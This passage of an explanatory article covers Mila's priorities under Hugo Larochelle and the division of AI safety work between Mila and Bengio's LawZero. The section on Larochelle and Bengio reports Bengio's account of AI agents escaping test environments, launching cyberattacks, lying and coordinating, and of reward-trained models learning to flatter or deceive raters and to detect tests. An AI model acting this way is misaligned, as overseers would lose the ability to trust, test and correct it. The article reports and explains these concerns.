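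The article is a translation of a CTV News story, so the mistake may have been in the English original or introduced in translation. Bengio warned in the interview that companies were building AI that had its own goals and could escape confinement. The old title could mislead readers into thinking this warning came from the person in charge of Mila's research.

Except for Bengio's June 2025 announcement, these French-language texts date from after Larochelle's appointment. They show how writers described the new arrangement, not how Quebec's newspapers explained Bengio's departure when it happened.

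### LawZero's work credited to Mila

A related confusion appeared in English in November 2026. The line under the headline of the Be Giant essay on Scientist AI read "Mila is building one to be honest", where "one" meant an AI. The essay itself, by Jonathan Barry, more accurately described LawZero as a nonprofit that Bengio had founded and Mila had incubated. Editors often write the lines under headlines, which may explain the mismatch. But Barry also wrote that Canadians were building the alternative "at a Canadian institute", which could mean either organisation.

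Mila has repeatedly drawn attention to its part in LawZero's origins, which makes the mistake easier to understand. But the research belongs to LawZero, which has its own leaders, staff and donors, with Bengio directing the science. Larochelle is the scientific director of Mila.

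## Mila's direction under Larochelle

When Larochelle took over in September 2025, he told BetaKit that his three priorities were to keep the quality of Mila's research high, help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new startups. None of them was about AI safety, although he expected Mila to "play a big role in nurturing that technology the right way".

In November, he told Hemmadi that he was also encouraging more of what he calls "AI and x" research, where x is another field, such as ecology or medicine. Large companies mostly spend their money on making existing kinds of models bigger and turning them into products. He argued that universities and nonprofits can apply AI in areas that may not soon become big business. They can also work on technical problems that industry neglects, such as training models with much less energy or building systems that keep learning.

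Larochelle said Google had become less willing to publish its research and work with universities, which he thought understandable given the competition. But he wanted open scientific exchange, which was part of why he left Google for Mila.

Larochelle has limited means of changing what Mila's researchers do. The scientific director decides who may be affiliated with the institute, encourages collaboration, helps with fundraising and advises on startup programmes. The professors mostly work for universities and choose their own topics, and Larochelle told BetaKit that his job was to "nudge" them in interesting directions. A new director's influence should therefore appear first in Mila's programmes and partnerships, and later in its research.

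### Papers and people

Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* is best read as a baseline for Larochelle's tenure, because most of its figures cover a period that ended only about a month after he took office. In the year to October 2025, Mila's researchers published 725 peer-reviewed articles and had 657 projects under way. The institute welcomed 42 new faculty members, which it described as growth of 24%, and awarded 474 scholarships worth more than C$9 million. About two thirds of its students came from outside Canada.

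Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* followed in the autumn of 2026 under the slogan *Façonner l'avenir de l'intelligence* ("Shaping the future of intelligence"). Mila's output at the field's main conferences has probably held up or grown since 2024–25, when it counted more than 180 papers across NeurIPS 2024, ICLR 2025 and ICML 2025. In 2026 it counted over 80 at ICML, according to its news page, and announced over 90 at NeurIPS (Mila, 2026), for a total of more than 170 from two conferences.

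This is weak evidence about Larochelle's performance. Much of the work behind a 2026 paper may have started before he arrived, and a larger faculty should produce more papers whoever is in charge. Acceptance at a selective conference is also only a rough sign of quality.

Federal research chairs are another measure. In the 2024–25 report, Mila counted 14 renewals of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and one new appointment. In October 2026, Mila announced that five of its members had been appointed to chairs. The federal government had promised to expand the programme that June, so the increase may be due more to government policy than to Mila.

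### Startups and industry

Larochelle's commercial aims have produced the most visible activity, but Mila was already supporting startups before his appointment. It opened its Entrepreneurship Lab in 2022, and Quebec's economy ministry recognised the lab as an accredited incubator in 2025. By the 2024–25 report, the lab had supported more than 50 startups, which had raised over $100 million in total. Mila counted 53 startups founded by its researchers, 12 of them new that year.

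Mila did even more work with established companies, reporting 382 projects and engagements with 227 organisations. It added 49 partners, bringing the total to 176, and more than 100 students did internships in industry. It also joined the data centre companies 5C and Hypertec in a C$250 million plan for a research hub and a new campus in the Montreal borough of LaSalle. LawZero later chose the same two companies for computing power.

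Larochelle, Pisano and Boivin signed the foreword to that report. They promised to help researchers turn more discoveries into Canadian companies and to expand education about AI in the coming year, but did not list safety research among their plans.

In September 2025, three weeks into the job, Larochelle spoke at the ALL IN conference with Joelle Pineau, a McGill professor and Mila member, about how to bring Canadian research to market faster. Bengio also spoke at the conference, about safeguards.

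Mila has since acted on its promise about new companies, though it will take years to learn whether those companies succeed. By June 2026 it had created a Venture Scientist Fund with the investment firm Inovia Capital to finance companies that come out of research. In the autumn it was recruiting for a full-time, four-month bootcamp for scientists who want to found companies. New partners in 2026 included Neurosoft Bioelectronics, which works on brain-computer interfaces, and the broadcaster Télé-Québec.

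### Research that industry neglects

Mila was already doing a good deal of "AI and x" before Larochelle gave it that name. Four projects in the 2024–25 report show the range:

- Galileo, a model that learns from decades of satellite data, can quickly map a whole country's cropland, a task that used to take months.
- Refgen proposes new refrigerants, since most of those in use are potent greenhouse gases. Its designers built the physics of cooling into the training.
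- Another team used language models on more than 4,000 anonymised clinical reports to find out which signs clinicians emphasise when they diagnose autism.
- PRISM edits medical images to show how a scan would look without a disease, which helps doctors understand an AI system's diagnosis.

Larochelle's work with the ecologist Étienne Laliberté and the doctoral student Mélisande Teng on mapping trees from drone images combines several of his aims. Companies sell carbon credits for planting forests, and because fraud is a concern, an independent count of trees could make honest projects more credible. Laliberté co-founded a startup, Rubisco AI, to sell forest-monitoring technology. Its tree mapping helped a team win the $10 million XPRIZE Rainforest competition.

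An ecological problem can therefore become a business, so Larochelle's interest in neglected fields doesn't necessarily conflict with his interest in startups. The two could conflict when the people who would benefit can't pay. For example, Mila has been developing an AI agent called Allia with industrial partners since February 2025. Allia helps families of autistic children apply for financial aid, and may be hard to run at a profit.

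### Mila and LawZero in the national AI strategy

Canada published its new AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. Mila welcomed the plan the same day in its response, *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), and noted that the plan highlighted two "domestic champions": Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, and LawZero.

Mila took this as proof that Canada could build and scale "world-leading commercial solutions". The description fits Cohere but is odd for LawZero, which Bengio set up as a nonprofit to protect its research from commercial pressure.

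Mila described its own role in terms of its researchers, the Venture Scientist Fund, and projects with a public purpose, such as its work on AI for Indigenous languages and a partnership with Cohere on Quebec French. On this account, Mila supplies trained people, research and new companies to all of Canada, while LawZero develops its own advanced AI systems. Mila did not present LawZero's research as its own.

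Federal funding has followed a similar division. BetaKit reported in June that Mila, its two sister institutes and the federal Canadian AI Safety Institute would share more than C$200 million under the strategy. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, which Mila had housed a year earlier. LawZero could therefore receive more than the other four organisations combined, though the sums come from different governments and may cover different periods.

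On 17 September, the day after LawZero's announcement, Ottawa made Mila responsible for the part of the strategy on open-source AI, meaning models that people can usually download, modify and use for free. Solomon, the AI minister, would not give a final figure but told reporters the backing was "in the tens of millions". Pisano confirmed Mila was still negotiating the funding, according to BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*.

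The same day, Mila (2026) announced an initiative, backed by new investment, to build open-source AI with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The two were already partners under an earlier agreement, which Mozilla had described as its first with a major AI research lab. Mozilla wanted that agreement to give people and countries more choice in the AI they use.

Open-source work fits Larochelle's preference for open science, but it also creates a safety problem, because someone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Larochelle has studied a version of this problem in his research on toxic text.

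### Larochelle and Bengio on safety

Larochelle's public statements on safety have been short and mostly about institutions. In Mila's response to the strategy, he named the Canadian AI Safety Institute and "our own AI Safety Studio" as ways for Canada to guide AI responsibly and "on our own terms". He had told Hemmadi the previous autumn that he wanted to promote responsible adoption and that Canada could lead differently from Silicon Valley. In a September 2026 interview with Mon Carnet, a Quebec technology podcast, he discussed independent evaluators inside the large AI laboratories.

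Bengio was much more alarmed that month. "We're losing control," he told AFP (2026), as employees of major AI companies were resigning with warnings about threats to human life. Five days earlier, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he had set out his explanation for recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and launched cyberattacks.

He blames two training methods, imitating human writing and learning from reward, as he did in his February 2025 paper on Scientist AI. He adds that a model rewarded for pleasing human raters may learn to flatter or deceive them without anyone intending it, and that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to cooperate.

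Larger models with more training are better at finding whatever earns a reward. Bengio therefore expects the misbehaviour to get worse as AI improves, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. He calls these explanations hypotheses. He wants effective governance as well as a new training method.

Independent evaluators could find dangerous behaviour in models that companies are building now, without waiting for anyone to invent a safer kind of AI. But those models would still be trained in the way that Bengio blames for the behaviour, and he warned in 2024 that capable agents might detect that they were being tested.

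The two approaches are compatible, since a government could require outside evaluation while paying for research on new training methods. Bengio and Larochelle differ more clearly in urgency. Bengio believes the main method of building advanced AI is unsafe and has reorganised his career around replacing it. Larochelle has treated safety as one of a large institute's responsibilities, alongside adoption, startups and basic research.

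### Has safety research left Mila?

The research Bengio cares about most has probably moved to LawZero. He directs the science there, the author affiliations on the July 2026 paper also suggest the move, and the new government money for that research is going to LawZero.

Mila's 2024–25 report shows how much the institute's reputation in AI safety had depended on Bengio. The most prominent safety items in the governance chapter were the launch of LawZero, the International AI Safety Report and the donations for his work. Without him, Mila would have had much less to report about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

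Some of Mila's members are working on the kind of system that worries Bengio. The NeurIPS 2026 programme compiled by Mila includes *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, on training agents by reward. Mila's professors choose their own subjects, and the programme also includes work on crystals, rodent movement and fairness in statistical prediction. In November 2026 Mila invited researchers and companies to a meeting on how to develop, govern and deploy high-performing and secure agents.

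Mila has added several safety programmes since the start of 2025, the year Bengio stepped down. It opened the AI Safety Studio that year, and the studio's first project aimed to reduce the risks when people in psychological distress use chatbots. In August 2025 Mila started a policy fellowship that pairs 13 specialists from government, industry and elsewhere with its researchers. Their topics include who is accountable when several AI agents interact. In June 2026 Mila partnered with ROOST, an organisation that makes open-source tools for online safety. The partnership's first focus is protecting young people.

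Mila's professors also continue to work on safety. One team at Mila and McGill studied why models invent facts. They found that meaningless input activates concepts inside a model, which then supplies structure the input lacks, and proposed blocking this process before a false answer reaches the user. Another group built OpenFake, a collection of political images for training and testing deepfake detectors. Detectors trained on it did considerably better than those trained on older collections.

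AJung Moon, a core Mila member at McGill, received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2026. According to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, she draws on safety engineering from older industries to develop ways to test whether AI and robots are safe before they are used. She and her colleagues had earlier reviewed nearly 800 measures of AI's ethical and social effects. Most assessed a model or its output, and few examined how harm arises from the whole system around it.

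Another Mila professor, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal, co-chairs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Bengio remains a core member of Mila, so even his safety research has not left completely.

The evidence suggests that AI safety research has been split between Mila and LawZero more than it has left Mila. Of the two, LawZero now does most of the research on keeping very capable AI under human control. Mila still works on harm to users, deception with AI-generated images, testing and public policy. Its website lists "responsible AI" as one of six strategic priorities, alongside health, the environment and energy, science, language and images, and robotics, but does not list AI safety separately.
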